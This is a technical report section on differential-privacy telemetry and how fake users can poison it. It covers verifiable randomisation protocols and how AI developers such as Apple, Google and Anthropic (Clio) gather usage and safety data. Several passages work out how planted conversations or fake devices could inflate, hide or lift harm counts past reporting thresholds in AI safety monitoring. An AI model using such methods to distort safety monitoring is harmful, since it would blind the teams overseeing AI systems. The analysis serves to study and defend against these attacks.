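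Two zero-knowledge proofs prevent a fake user from writing "yes" four times in the list. The first shows that every encrypted entry is an allowed category, and the second shows that the list contains a permitted combination of categories. For the second proof, the device encodes category j as z^j, where z is larger than the number of times any category may appear, so the sum of the entries determines how often each category occurs. The device then proves that the encrypted sum equals one of the d permitted totals without revealing which.

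The lists get longer with more categories. At ε = 1 with 32 categories, the true category should make up about 8% of the entries and each of the others about 3%, which a short list can only approximate. Kato and colleagues tried limiting lists to 100 and 1,000 entries and found that k-ary randomised response lost noticeable accuracy at 100. Unary encoding needs a separate list for each category, and a third proof that exactly one list has the mix for a true category. In local hashing, the server chooses the hash function, so an attacker cannot search for a favourable one.

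The device does not know which entry the server decrypted, so a fake user cannot use selective dropout to withhold unfavourable reports. The drawback is that the device must stay connected for two round trips. The server sends its concealed choice and the device returns the list, then the server issues a random challenge and the device answers it.

### Hiding the noise from the sender

Many devices connect only briefly, so telemetry designers prefer each one to send a single message. *Vεrity* (Bell-Clark, Gascón and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly by Google researchers, presents a way to do this after a one-time setup. It also explains why the device must not see the noise. Suppose a device learns, before committing to an answer, whether the procedure will flip it. A fake user who wants to send "yes" can then claim "no" whenever a flip is coming and "yes" otherwise. The server always receives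 "yes", even though the randomisation and the proof are correct every time.

Vεrity prevents this with homomorphic encryption, which allows a computer to calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it.

1. During setup, the device and the server create an encryption key that neither can use alone to decrypt. Each also chooses half of a secret seed and gives the other an encrypted copy.
2. To report, the device encrypts its answer. Working only on encrypted data, it then generates random bits from the combined seed and uses them to decide whether to flip the answer.
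3. The device partly decrypts the result and sends it to the server, with proofs that it encrypted a valid answer and did its part of the decryption correctly.
4. The server repeats the calculation on the same encrypted data, which should give an identical result, and then finishes the decryption. It learns the noisy report and nothing else about the answer.

The procedure flips the answer only if all k random bits are 1, which happens with probability 1/2^k. With two bits, this is the two-coin method, with ε = ln 3. With one bit, it would flip half of all answers and the reports would contain no information, so ln 3 is the smallest useful budget in the published version.

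With three bits, which gives ε of about 2, a report takes the device 1,424 seconds and the server 1,473 seconds, or about 24 minutes each. The device spends 1,216 of those seconds proving that it encrypted a valid answer and only 73 calculating with encrypted data. Setup takes about another 42 minutes and more than 9 gigabytes of key material, and each report adds about 86 megabytes. Bell-Clark and colleagues measured these times on an Intel server processor, and a phone would probably be slower. One run can produce noise for up to 8,192 answers, but that doesn't help a device that answers one question a month.

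The paper's other protocol, Vεrity-Auth, needs a third party that knows the true answer, such as a hospital that knows a patient's test result. The third party signs the answer in a form that it cannot later recognise, and the device proves that it randomised a signed answer. This stops false answers as well as malformed reports, although fake users can still see the noise and drop out. The device takes about 8 milliseconds to produce the main proof, and the server takes under 4 milliseconds to check it. *Efficient Verifiable Differential Privacy with Input Authenticity* (Bontekoe, Asghar and Turkmen, 2025) also relies on authenticated answers and reports less than 2 seconds of work for each client and 5 to 7 milliseconds for the server.

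Authorised answers would suit few safety questions, because nobody else can certify that a user found a reply harmful.

### Committing before the server replies

Haochen Sun, Jacob Imola and Xi He designed a much faster three-message protocol that lets the device see its report.

1. **Commitment.** The device chooses its answer and its own random numbers and sends the server a commitment to them. A commitment works like a sealed envelope: the server cannot read the contents, and the device cannot change them. A first proof shows that the contents are valid.
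2. **Server randomness.** The server sends the device fresh random numbers.
3. **Report with proof.** The device combines both sets of random numbers, randomises its answer and sends the report. A second proof shows that this report follows from the contents of the commitment and the server's numbers.

For the yes-or-no question at ε = ln 3, the device and the server could each contribute a number from 0 to 3. The device would add the two, divide by 4 and flip its answer if the remainder was 0. As long as one side chooses at random, without knowing the other's number, the remainder is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 or 3. The server never sees the device's number, so it cannot tell whether the device flipped the answer.

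Without the first message, the device would have the server's number before choosing its own. It could then try new numbers until one produced the report the attacker wanted, and send that report with a valid proof. Sun and colleagues prove that this resampling attack works on any protocol with a single round trip in which the device can see its own report, unless the reports the attacker wants are extremely rare. A report with a one-in-twenty chance takes about twenty tries. Vεrity avoids the attack by encrypting the report. Vεrity-Auth avoids it because the device registers its secret key before the third party supplies the other part of the randomness.

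The commitment works only if the server limits each account to one commitment per question. Otherwise, a device could claim a lost connection and start again, which amounts to resampling. Bell-Clark and colleagues discuss the same problem for Vεrity-Auth and suggest that the third party return the old signature when a user asks twice. Both remedies require someone to keep a record of who has already taken part, which is difficult to combine with a system like Apple's that discards identifiers on arrival.

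The proofs are short and cover the plain calculation rather than an encrypted one. Sun and colleagues implemented the protocol for two methods, PI-RAPPOR and Hadamard Response.

| | PI-RAPPOR | Hadamard Response |
|---|---|---|
| Device computation | 233–248 ms | 104–114 ms |
| Server computation | 14–16 ms | 9–11 ms |
| Total delay on a slow mobile connection | 405–421 ms | 271–284 ms |
| Data exchanged | about 1 kilobyte | about 1 kilobyte |

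The delays barely change between 3 and 4,095 categories. A server could check a million reports in 2.5 to 4.3 hours, compared with about 50 years for a million separate Vεrity reports. But Sun and colleagues ran the device's part on server hardware, requesting 32 processor cores, and calculated the network delay from a model. The half-second figure was therefore not measured on phones. They also assume that the server follows the protocol, while Vεrity protects users' answers even if the server does not.

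### What withholding reports still achieves

A fake user in this protocol can still look at the finished report and decide not to send it. In the yes-or-no counter with ε = 1, a fake user who denies harm and withholds every "yes" sends a "no" 73% of the time. Each "no" subtracts 0.58 from the count, so this user lowers it by 0.43 on average. The table shows the effect on the earlier counter, with 100,000 genuine users, a true rate of 2% and 1,000 fake users.

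| What the protocol guarantees | Estimate if the fakes claim harm | Estimate if the fakes deny harm |
|---|---|---|
| Only that the report is an allowed one | 3.55% | 1.40% |
| Correct randomisation, but the sender sees the report | 3.13% | 1.56% |
| Correct randomisation, and the sender does not see the report | 2.97% | 1.98% |

The faster protocol is only a modest obstacle to someone who wants to hide harm. They would need about 4,700 fake users instead of 3,440 to bring the expected estimate to zero. If the report is hidden from its sender, no number of fake users can do this. The faster protocol does leave some evidence, because the server can count the devices that sent a commitment and then nothing. In this example, 269 of the 1,000 fake users would stop after the commitment, but that might not be noticeable among 100,000 phones on unreliable connections.

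### Where the √d improvement applies

Proofs help more when estimating the whole distribution over a long list of categories. In RAPPOR, the device randomises every bit of a string with one bit per category, then sends the string. In PI-RAPPOR, a report has the same chance of supporting each category as in RAPPOR, but it is compressed into two numbers. In Hadamard Response, each category has its own row of plus and minus signs, and the device reports a column number, favouring columns where its category has a plus.

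With any of these three methods, fake users who can forge reports add a summed error of order βd/ε, where β is their share of all reporters. Sun and colleagues prove that, for ε up to 1, selective dropout adds only about β√d/ε. Forged reports can all be identical, so their errors add up in the same categories. With selective dropout, the reports are correctly randomised and differ from one another, so their errors partly cancel even when fake users choose which ones to send.

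HST's error is about β√d/ε with or without proofs, because its public lists of signs already stop fake users from sending identical reports. A forger in HST can reverse a sign, which changes the total twice as much as withholding it.

The simulations used ε = 1 and made 10% of reporters fake. The table gives the error as a multiple of the error without an attack, for a million reporters and 4,095 categories. The HST figures are for evenly spread answers.

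| Method | Selective dropout | Forged reports |
|---|---|---|
| PI-RAPPOR | 1.2 | 122 |
| Hadamard Response | 1.3 | 125–126 |
| HST | 1.2 | 1.7 |

The reduction of about a hundredfold is real, but selective dropout looks harmless here partly because the estimates are poor even without an attack. By PI-RAPPOR's variance formula, the errors without an attack add up to about 6.5 over the 4,095 categories, whereas two real distributions can differ by at most 2. With fewer categories, noise hides less of the attack's effect. In a test with three categories and a million reporters, only 1% of them fake, selective dropout made the error about four times as large as it was without an attack.

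The factor of √d also does not apply to a single chosen category. Suppose 5% of users are fake in Hadamard Response with ε = 1, and they target a category whose true frequency is 1 in 32 (about 3.1%). Forged reports raise the estimate to about 13.8%, selective dropout raises it to about 10.9%, and false answers alone raise it to 8.0%. For a safety team concerned about one kind of harm, limiting fake users to false answers would therefore remove about half of the added distortion, far less than the √32-fold (about 5.7-fold) reduction for the whole list.

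HST might be the simpler choice for many developers because it needs no proofs, although the server has to process a list of d signs for every reporter. In these simulations, forged reports in HST caused at most 2.7 times as much total error as selective dropout in the verified methods, and sometimes only slightly more.

### Checks that need no change to the device

Sun and colleagues offer two checks for companies that cannot update their users' devices. The server runs both on reports it already holds. For RAPPOR, it compares every pair of reports and removes those that are too similar, because honest reports are nearly unrelated. For Hadamard Response, it counts how often each column number occurs and cuts any count above a limit.

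Both checks work well against identical forged reports on long lists. With 4,095 categories and a million reporters, the limit on column counts reduced the error under Hadamard Response from about 125 times the honest error to 1.15 times or less. In a smaller RAPPOR test with 10,000 reporters, removing similar reports reduced the error from 12 times the honest level to slightly below it, because the filter also removed some of the noise.

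These checks are much weaker on the short category lists a safety team would use. Under RAPPOR with 63 categories, even identical forged reports usually pass, because the similarity limit is about 360 and two identical reports score about 248. Under Hadamard Response with 31 categories, the limit for one column is about 9% of all reports. If genuine answers are evenly spread, each column already receives about 3%, so fakes making up roughly 6% of reporters could all send the same column before the server cuts anything. An attacker targeting one category can also spread the fake reports over the 16 columns that support it and stay far below the limit in each. For a million reports, the RAPPOR check also requires about 500 billion pairwise comparisons, though a sampled version needs fewer if the server knows roughly how many users could be fake.

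### Shuffling and floods of messages

Another way to limit fake users is to add the noise somewhere other than the device. Shuffling does this only partly, and some shuffled protocols are easier to attack than ordinary LDP. In a leading protocol for counting yes answers, a device sends "+1" if its answer is yes, and may add a small random number of "+1" and "−1" messages as noise. The shuffler then removes the senders' names. *Defense against Poisoning Attacks under Shuffle-DP* points out that a single fake user can therefore send about as many "+1" messages as there are users. If 2% of 100,000 users had a harmful reply, one account could raise the reported rate to nearly 100%.

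Colluding or fake users also weaken privacy. *Fully Oblivious Differential Privacy for Frequency Estimation in the Augmented Shuffle Model* (Murakami, Sei and Eriguchi, 2026) gives an example with 600,000 users, 10% of whom share their messages with the company. The company can subtract these messages from the shuffled batch, leaving fewer messages to mask those of the other users, and ε can rise from 1 to 7.2.

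Some earlier protocols fix the number of messages per user so the server can detect when too many arrive, but most of them cannot then recover the correct count. The defence in the shuffling paper, from the 2026 proceedings of the database conference SIGMOD, detects the extra messages and recovers the count by counting the same users several times in groups of different sizes. With eight users, the server counts each user alone, then four pairs, two groups of four and finally all eight. Each group has its own shuffler and an identifier known only to its members, which keeps outsiders from flooding it with messages.

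The server then works upwards, starting with single users. It discards any user's result that is too far from both 0 and 1 to be due to noise. At each higher level, it compares a group's total with the sum of its two halves. If they differ by more than the noise allows, it uses the sum instead. If a fake user sends 5,000 extra messages in the final count of all users, that count will differ too much from the sum of its two halves, and the server will use the sum. To stay undetected, the fake user would have to keep every count within the range of the noise.

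Without attackers, the error is of the same order as in the original protocol. With one attacker, the error in counting yes answers grows like the cube of log n, and with several, it is multiplied by the number of attackers. Each user has to take part in the count at every level, which means 18 counts when there are 100,000 users. The analysis assumes that the number of attackers grows no faster than a power of log n, so it does not cover a fixed share of fake users, such as the 5% in most attack papers.

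The same paper says that the local model "inherently resists poisoning attacks", since each user adds noise independently and "integrity can be verified at the user side". This is right in the sense that an LDP server can accept one report per account and reject anything outside the allowed set, so no single account can flood the count. But if the remark means that the server can tell whether a device randomised honestly, it conflicts with the lower bounds by Cheu and colleagues, which show that forged messages do more damage than false answers in any protocol where devices send one unchecked message. Those bounds don't apply to the protocols of Kato, Bell-Clark, Sun and their colleagues, which require each message to come with a proof that only an honest calculation can produce.

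### Adding the noise in protected hardware

A fake user has no randomiser to skip if the device adds no noise. In one protocol that Murakami and colleagues build on, users send their true answers to a shuffler, which discards some at random, adds dummy answers for every category and shuffles them all together. The company subtracts the expected number of dummies from each category's count and divides by the probability that the shuffler keeps an answer. If that probability is one half, a fake answer has an even chance of being kept and counts double if it is, so it counts as one user on average. Fake users cannot influence which answers the shuffler keeps.

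Users now have to trust the shuffler with their true answers. Murakami and colleagues therefore run it in a trusted execution environment (TEE), where outsiders can check which program is running. Google already runs some of its analytics in TEEs.

Even with this hardware, an operator may be able to observe which parts of memory the program uses and which branches it follows, and infer users' answers from the pattern. The algorithms by Murakami and colleagues add placeholder entries for each category so that these patterns reveal very little. With 100 million users and 100 million items, the algorithms finish in 16 hours or less. An ordinary noisy count inside the TEE would take about 270 days, because it has to go through the entire table for every user to hide which entry changed. This slowness should not matter for a list of 32 kinds of harm, because the table is so small. A safety team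 could probably run the ordinary count and add noise once at the end.

### Secure aggregation

A company can also avoid special hardware by splitting each answer between two servers run by different organisations. Henry Corrigan-Gibbs and Dan Boneh introduced the best-known system of this type, Prio, in 2017. A device with the answer x (1 for yes, 0 for no) picks a random number r and sends r to one server and x − r to the other, with all arithmetic done modulo a large prime. Each number looks random on its own. Each server adds up the numbers it receives from all devices, and the servers combine only their two totals, which gives the number of yes answers.

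Without a further check, a fake user could split the number 1,000 instead of 0 or 1 and add a thousand complaints at once. Prio therefore requires a validity proof with each report. For a yes-or-no answer x, the equation x(x − 1) = 0 holds only if x is 0 or 1, and the servers can jointly check it without learning x. For d categories, the device splits a list of d numbers and proves that each is 0 or 1 and that they add up to 1. Each accepted report from a fake user can then add only one vote to one category.

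The Internet Engineering Task Force has been standardizing this approach as the Distributed Aggregation Protocol, which specifies how devices upload their split answers and how two servers check and add them. In 2025 it was still an Internet-Draft, the stage before publication as a standard, and it may have advanced since. The drafts require a minimum number of reports in each total but let the operator decide whether to add differential privacy and whether to check who is uploading.

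The servers, rather than the devices, become the weak point, because the answers stay private only if the two servers do not pool their data, and a dishonest server can falsify the total. Sun and He (2025) point out in *VDDP* that if the servers also add the noise, a server can draw it from the wrong distribution and blame any odd result on chance. Their protocol makes each server prove that it generated its noise correctly. Producing the proofs is at least 50 times faster than in an earlier system, which took over half an hour for a single number at a very strict privacy setting.

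### What false answers can still do

Designs that hide the report from its sender or move the noise step off the device limit an attacker to little more than input manipulation. By the earlier gain formulas, false answers raise a category's estimate by at most the fake users' share of reporters, m/(n + m), whatever ε is. The protocol by Sun and colleagues does not achieve this limit, because selective dropout still adds an error of about β√d/ε over the whole distribution. That error grows as the category list gets longer or ε gets smaller.

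These protocols most limit an attacker who wants to hide harm, because fake users who deny harm can then only dilute the rate, as they could in an ordinary count. Exaggerating a rare harm still takes few fake users. If 100 out of a million genuine users report a harm, 100 false reports double the count, however well the protocol checks them.

None of these protocols checks that each report comes from a different person. A valid proof shows that some computer did the calculation correctly, and one computer can do so for thousands of accounts. At the speeds measured on server hardware, generating reports for 5,000 fake users would take about 20 minutes with PI-RAPPOR and about 82 days with Vεrity, though an attacker could split the work across many rented machines. Vεrity-Auth comes closest to such a check, but only because the hospital already knows who its patients are. Elsewhere, the number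 of fake users depends on how hard the company makes it to open an account.

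## What AI developers collect and which privacy model they use

The weaknesses of LDP matter for AI safety monitoring only if developers use LDP to collect safety data. Apple adds noise on users' devices, but it does so to learn which prompts and topics are popular. The published systems closest to safety monitoring, from Anthropic and Google, work from users' unaltered data and add noise only to the totals or not at all.

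### What became of the early systems

The paper on the Chrome system dates from 2014 and the one on the Windows system from 2017, and neither shows whether its system still runs. Apple's description of its emoji counts is also from 2017. Google's researchers have since turned to other designs, and none of the newer Google systems described below relies on the device to hide each answer with noise. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) cites Apple's system as its example of local noise.

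### Apple Intelligence

Apple has kept the local approach for its AI features. It polls devices about Genmoji prompts, as described earlier, and has said it would extend the method to Image Playground, Image Wand, Memories Creation, Writing Tools and Visual Intelligence. A randomised reply may name a different prompt fragment or report no match, so the device in effect chooses among several categories.

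Apple can discover a term once hundreds of people use it, and a fake device that skips the randomiser counts for at least as much as an honest user of the term. A few hundred fake devices should therefore be enough to make a term look popular. Apple does not explain how it picks the fragments it asks about, so it is unclear whether an attacker could introduce a new term or only promote one already on Apple's list.

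Apple uses a different procedure for longer texts such as emails:

1. A language model writes many synthetic messages on different topics, without access to any user's email.
2. Apple converts each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that captures features such as its language, topic and length, and sends the embeddings to a small number of participating devices.
3. Each device computes embeddings for a few of the user's recent emails and finds the synthetic message closest to them.
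4. The device sends a noisy signal about its choice, and Apple estimates which synthetic messages devices chose most often.

Apple can use the winning messages as training or test data for features such as email summaries. It can also write variations on them, for example by changing tennis to soccer, and run another round.

A fake device in this scheme can vote for a message but cannot submit its own text. The effect of a false vote could carry over between rounds, because a topic that wins the first round supplies the candidates for the next. Random polling does not reduce the share of fake devices, so if 1% of participating devices are fake, about 1% of the polled devices will be too. But it makes an attack harder, since the attacker has to control 1% of all participating devices to get 1% of a small sample.

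The likely harm is that Apple tests or trains its features on topics that few people write about. Apple does not list measuring harmful outputs or misuse among its purposes for these counts.

### Topic counts in Google's Recorder app

Google's Recorder app for Pixel phones transcribes and summarises speech. To find out what people use it for, Google collects true data and processes it in protected hardware (a TEE). Lagzdin and Ramage (2025), in *Toward provably private insights into AI use*, describe the steps:

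1. If a user has turned on a setting called "Improve for everyone", the phone encrypts some of the user's transcripts and uploads them.
2. A key service inside a TEE releases the decryption keys only to programs that the phone has approved.
3. Inside another TEE, Google's small language model Gemma sorts each transcript into a topic, such as a reminder or a business meeting.
4. A program counts the transcripts under each topic, adds noise to the counts and releases only the noisy counts to Google.

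This is central differential privacy, with ε = 1 in Lagzdin and Ramage's example. If each upload falls under one topic, noise at that setting typically changes a count by only a few uploads. In the LDP counter with 100,000 users, the noise had a standard deviation of about 300 users at the same ε. Tandon's *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use* puts a Recorder batch at up to roughly 100,000 inputs. A thousand fabricated transcripts in a batch of that size could raise a topic's share by about one percentage point, and the noise would not magnify their effect.

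It is less clear how many fabricated transcripts one fake user can send. Lagzdin and Ramage describe the guarantee as covering each user, but according to Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, the software treats every upload as a separate unit, so a guarantee per user depends on how often each device uploads. For the same reason, a fake user whose device manages to upload ten transcripts counts ten times. Google plans to add an identifier to each upload so that the TEE can group uploads from one device. The device would supply this identifier, so an attacker could invent a new one for each upload unless Google also checks where it came from.

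For sums, but not counts, the software also limits how much one upload can add. If an analyst does not choose the limit, the software uses an estimate of the 83rd percentile of contributions, based on a random part of the data. If 5% of uploads were fake and contained very large values, the limit would rise to about the 87th percentile of genuine contributions, giving the fake uploads slightly more weight.

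Google's papers also discuss "Sybil attacks", but usually as a threat to privacy rather than to the accuracy of counts. *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) describes a service provider that sends specially constructed messages to learn about one targeted person. Differential privacy protects that person because the noise hides a single upload even if the attacker knows all the others, but it does not make the total accurate. Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues are therefore making a claim about privacy when they write that differential privacy "addresses Sybils".

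The system's checks protect users from Google by letting a phone verify which program will process its transcript. Neither account of the system describes a way for the server to verify that the transcript came from a real recording.

Google uses the counts to understand its product. Lagzdin and Ramage suggest that a language model inside the TEE could also grade the accuracy of Recorder's summaries or judge whether a user is frustrated. Analysts can change what they ask the model without weakening the privacy guarantee, so Google could use the same system to count harmful outputs, though the published examples do not include such a count.

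### Clio and Anthropic's enforcement

Anthropic uses a system called Clio for safety monitoring. People's conversations with Claude are already on Anthropic's servers, and *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes how the company studies them without having staff read them. The system adds no formal privacy noise.

Clio takes a sample of conversations, and Claude answers preset questions about each one, such as what the user wanted, while leaving out private details. Clio groups similar answers into clusters and discards any cluster with too few accounts or conversations. Claude then writes a title and summary for each remaining cluster and, in a final check, removes clusters that still contain private information. Tamkin and colleagues chose these safeguards because formal guarantees such as differential privacy are difficult to apply to free-text descriptions. In a test on 19,476 synthetic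 conversations, Clio recovered the true categories with 94% accuracy.

Anyone with a consumer account can contribute a conversation to the sample. For safety investigations, Anthropic also runs Clio on some of the API traffic from developers, according to the post that accompanied the paper, Anthropic's *Clio* (2024). Anthropic's trust and safety staff search the clusters for likely violations, such as misleading fundraising emails. They can then review the individual accounts behind a cluster and take action. When the post appeared, Clio's results did not trigger enforcement automatically.

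In late September 2024, staff used this process to find a network of automated accounts that were producing spam for search engines. The violation was visible only in the pattern across accounts, since no single conversation broke the rules. Anthropic also used Clio to look for unexpected harms after it launched a feature that lets Claude operate a computer, and to watch for election-related misuse before the 2024 US election. When Anthropic compared Clio's results with those of its existing safety classifiers, it found that the classifiers sometimes missed violating content in translation requests.

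A planted conversation counts as one conversation in Clio. Fake users can make a topic look more common or dilute the others, but they cannot cancel genuine conversations as they can in an LDP count. Anthropic's staff can also trace a suspicious cluster back to accounts, a defence that an LDP server lacks, so an attacker who plants conversations about a forbidden topic draws attention to the accounts used.

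In 2026 Anthropic renamed the system Anthropic Insights and ran studies designed by three outside research groups, each on about 250,000 conversations. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) discusses an adversary who plants conversations to make a topic look larger or a new cluster appear. The company treats this as a threat to the research, not to users' privacy, and thinks the method is impractical. Anthropic reveals the sampling period only after a study, so the attacker would not know when to act. The planted conversations would also have to survive random sampling from a very large volume of traffic, form a tight enough cluster and pass automated and human review. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) got planted conversations past the privacy layers of a local copy of Clio, and dispute that Anthropic's privacy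 audit rules out such attacks.

Anthropic's assessment covers the data it shares with outside researchers but not its internal use of the system, where the safety monitoring takes place. An attacker might find it easier to guess when internal monitoring happens, since Anthropic has said it watches closely around product launches and elections. But internal analysts can examine the accounts involved, while outside researchers see only the clusters.

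Clio can also exaggerate harm without any fake users. Anthropic warns researchers that cluster descriptions sometimes "assume the worst", partly because Claude's instructions slightly favour clusters that clearly describe harmful behaviour. If a question requires Claude to name a problem in every conversation, the results will overstate how often problems occur. A safety team that saw a new cluster would have to rule out these errors as well as an attack.

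### Urania

Google designed Urania to produce summaries like Clio's with a formal privacy guarantee. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) suggest in *URANIA* that such summaries could help a company detect chatbot use that violates its safety policies. Knop and Liu (2025), in *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use*, call the work a first step and report no deployment.

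Urania starts from true conversations on the company's server and adds noise at three points. It finds the centres of conversation clusters with a noisy algorithm, then adds noise to each cluster's size and skips clusters whose noisy size is below a threshold. For each remaining cluster, a language model assigns each conversation in a sample up to five keywords from a prepared list. Urania then adds noise to the keyword counts and keeps the most common keywords. A language model writes the summary from those keywords alone.

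Urania loses some detail because of the noise, and with stronger privacy it covered fewer topics than a simplified version of Clio that the researchers built for comparison. Yet in one comparison, language models judging the summaries preferred Urania's up to 70% of the time. Knop and Liu think the reliance on common keywords may make the summaries more focused.

Each planted conversation adds one to the size of a cluster and at most one to the count of each of five keywords. If the company uses ε = 1 for the cluster sizes, the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4 conversations, so it would barely affect a group of 50 planted ones. The guarantee applies to each conversation separately, so a user's influence grows with the number of conversations they hold. The prepared keyword list limits what an attacker can do to the description, because planted conversations can make some keywords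 more common but their text never reaches the model that writes the summary.

### Lifting a topic over the reporting threshold

Clio and Urania both hide clusters below a size threshold to protect privacy. Fake users can target this threshold even though no device adds noise, because a cluster just below it would appear in the results if it grew slightly.

Suppose a company samples 250,000 conversations out of 250 million, or one in 1,000, and discards clusters with fewer than 50 accounts. (The total and the minimum are invented.) An attacker who plants 50,000 similar conversations can expect about 50 of them to enter the sample. The attacker could do this with only 1,000 accounts. If each held 50 conversations, about 49 different accounts would appear in the sample on average, so a few more conversations would probably keep the cluster from being discarded.

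Those 50,000 conversations are only 0.02% of the traffic. Raising a topic's share of all conversations by one percentage point would take about 2.5 million, so an attacker needs far fewer conversations to make a topic appear than to make it look common. If the sample already included 40 genuine accounts for that topic, the attacker would need only about 10,000 conversations to supply the other ten.

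Anthropic plans to raise its minimums substantially in future studies with outside researchers, mainly to protect privacy. This would also make fake clusters harder to plant. If the minimum in the example rose from 50 accounts to 500, the attacker would need ten times as many conversations. But the results would then omit a real misuse campaign with 400 accounts in the sample. People who want to hide misuse can stay below any minimum by using few accounts, though other safety systems may still flag their individual conversations.

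Google plans a similar rule for the system behind the Recorder counts, which would let analysts require a minimum number of devices before the software releases a group's data. Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues warn that "fabricated inputs can boost the apparent size of a group". Their concern is again privacy, because an operator could add fabricated inputs to one person's data until the group was large enough to release. An outsider with enough fake devices could use the same method to create a false trend.

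### Zero-trust aggregation and SafetyCore

Google's plans for Android are the closest published case to safety telemetry from users' own devices. The Android System SafetyCore service checks content on the phone when an app requests a check. In Google Messages, it can detect nudity in images and videos, blur them and show a warning. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, May 2026) announced a system that would let Google learn how well such tools work without revealing any user's content.

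Gascón and Raykova write that SafetyCore will use the system to evaluate "metadata indicative of the effectiveness of its tools", but they do not list the data fields. Engineers want to measure a classifier's true positive rate, the share of harmful items it catches, and use it to adjust the classifier's thresholds. They need evidence from outside the classifier to tell whether it was right. One possible source is what users do after a warning, since Google Messages lets them view the image anyway or block the sender. Google has not said whether it would use these choices.

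Each phone encrypts its data and sends it in a single message. Google's server adds up the encrypted values from many phones without decrypting them. A small committee of other users' devices then helps the server decrypt the total, which is masked by differential privacy noise. The server does its work inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). Individual values stay encrypted there too, so a TEE failure alone would not expose anyone's data.

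Gascón and Raykova do not specify who generates the noise. In some similar systems, each device adds a small part of it, too little to protect the device's answer without encryption. Either way, encryption protects each report, rather than randomising the answer, so this is not LDP.

The announcement is unclear about whether the system has launched. Gascón and Raykova write that Google is using it to improve SafetyCore's classifiers, but also that SafetyCore "will" use it. Google's *Understanding Android System SafetyCore* states that the company does not receive the results of SafetyCore's classifications, and its help page for sensitive content warnings still said the same in September 2026. Reporting may not have begun, or Google may not count sending encrypted statistics as sharing results.

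SafetyCore may also reach more apps. In the same month, *More Android apps could soon save you from sending accidental nudes* (Siddiqui and AssembleDebug, 2026) reported code in a test version of Android that connects SafetyCore to the system's photo picker. Other apps could then request a nudity check before a user sends a picture. Google may never release the feature, and its effect on the planned statistics is unknown.

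**Malicious devices.** Gascón and Raykova do not discuss phones that send false data in their announcement. Their system probably uses the protocol proposed in *Willow* (Bell-Clark, Gascón and colleagues, 2024), because the two share the same design and Gascón and Raykova both worked on Willow. *Willow* assumes that an attacker may control any number of devices and choose what they report. It leaves out input validation, though Bell-Clark and colleagues believe they could add checks from an earlier protocol.

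A device in Willow must provide a zero-knowledge proof about its encryption key, which it can prepare before it knows what it will report. In the published version, a fake device could therefore send an oversized value, which Prio's validity proofs would prevent. The protocol separately checks that the server counts each contribution only once, but it does not require devices to have fixed identities, so one person posing as a thousand devices could make a thousand contributions. Google may well have added limits on values and on who can take part.

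Fake devices could also prevent a count from finishing. In Willow, a corrupted committee member can force the server to abandon a count, although the member has to decide before seeing the result. The experiments assumed committees of 100. If Google picked such a committee at random and 1% of eligible devices were fake, the committee would include at least one fake device 63% of the time. According to the Willow paper, a stronger version could prevent corrupted members from stopping a count, but it would require more communication.

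A later paper, *WillowFold* (Hafezi, Abbaszadeh and colleagues, 2026), closed a gap in Willow's security proof and reduced the work of checking the server's total, which now takes under a second with 8 million devices. Neither change would stop a device from reporting a false value.

False values could matter because Google intends to adjust its classifiers in response to the statistics. Someone who wants to send unwanted nude images has a motive to make the filter look too strict. If enough fake phones reported mistaken warnings, engineers might raise the threshold, and the filter would miss more nude images. Google could probably detect the problem by testing the new threshold on known images before releasing it.

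### Product trends and safety monitoring

| System | Who can contribute | Where the noise enters | Purpose and status | What fake users could change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, Genmoji prompts | Users who share device analytics | On the device (LDP) | Product trends; in use | Make a prompt fragment look popular |
| Apple, synthetic emails | Users who share device analytics | On the device (LDP) | Test and training data; in use in beta software when announced | Promote topics that Apple has proposed |
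| Google, Recorder | Users who turn on "Improve for everyone" | On the totals, inside a TEE | Product trends; in use | Raise a topic by about their share of uploads |
| Anthropic, Clio | People who use Claude, with some exclusions | None | Research and safety enforcement; in use | Inflate a topic or lift it over the threshold |
| Google, Urania | Chatbot users | On the server, at three stages | Research framework; no reported deployment | Inflate a topic or lift it over the threshold |
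| Google, SafetyCore | Android phones; exact group not stated | On the total; source of the noise not stated | Accuracy of safety classifiers; launch unclear | Distort error rates, by an amount that depends on unpublished checks |

Less is clear about other developers. OpenAI's estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal planning or psychosis, given earlier, come from automated detection in conversations, not from noisy device reports. Microsoft's known LDP system counted application usage in Windows. Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues mention two Meta systems that use TEEs, one for large-scale analytics and one that runs AI tools on WhatsApp messages. The developer of an encrypted assistant like the WhatsApp system cannot read the conversations, so it has a strong reason to want private misuse counts. Meta's use of TEEs does not show whether or how it collects such counts.

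The published descriptions from Apple, Google and Anthropic contain no case of LDP used to monitor the safety of an AI system. Apple uses LDP to track product trends. The nearest precedent is Google's count of changed homepages in Chrome, which used local noise to look for harm from unwanted software. These descriptions do not cover OpenAI, Microsoft or Meta, and unpublished practice may differ at any of these companies. Developers have good reason to keep some safety methods secret. Anthropic, for instance, removed descriptions of how users got around its safeguards from the results it gave to outside researchers.

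## Recorded cases of fake accounts and manipulated AI feedback

Most attack papers assume that between 1% and 10% of reporting users are fake, but do not address whether anyone could assemble that many accounts unnoticed. Market prices for verified accounts and AI companies' fraud reports give a rough answer. Studies of leaderboard votes and user ratings, which have no privacy noise added, show what fake users could do to AI feedback.

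### What fake accounts cost

Many services require a phone number for each new account and text a code to it. Sellers get round this by receiving the codes on numbers they control. *Mapping the online manipulation economy*, a 2025 paper in *Science*, introduced an index of what these verifications cost. The Star's *How much does an army of bots cost?* (2025) gives the average prices: $0.08 for Facebook, $0.10 for X and Instagram, $0.12 for Amazon, $0.89 for Telegram and $1.02 for WhatsApp. Verifications cost more for WhatsApp and Telegram, where other users can see an account's phone number. Cao and colleagues cite older prices for Google accounts that are in a similar range.

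None of these platforms is an AI service, so the table uses the lowest and highest averages. With n genuine reporters, it takes nβ/(1 − β) fake accounts to make up a share β of all reporters.

| Genuine reporters | Fake share | Fake accounts | Cost at $0.08 each | Cost at $1.02 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1% | 1,010 | $81 | $1,030 |
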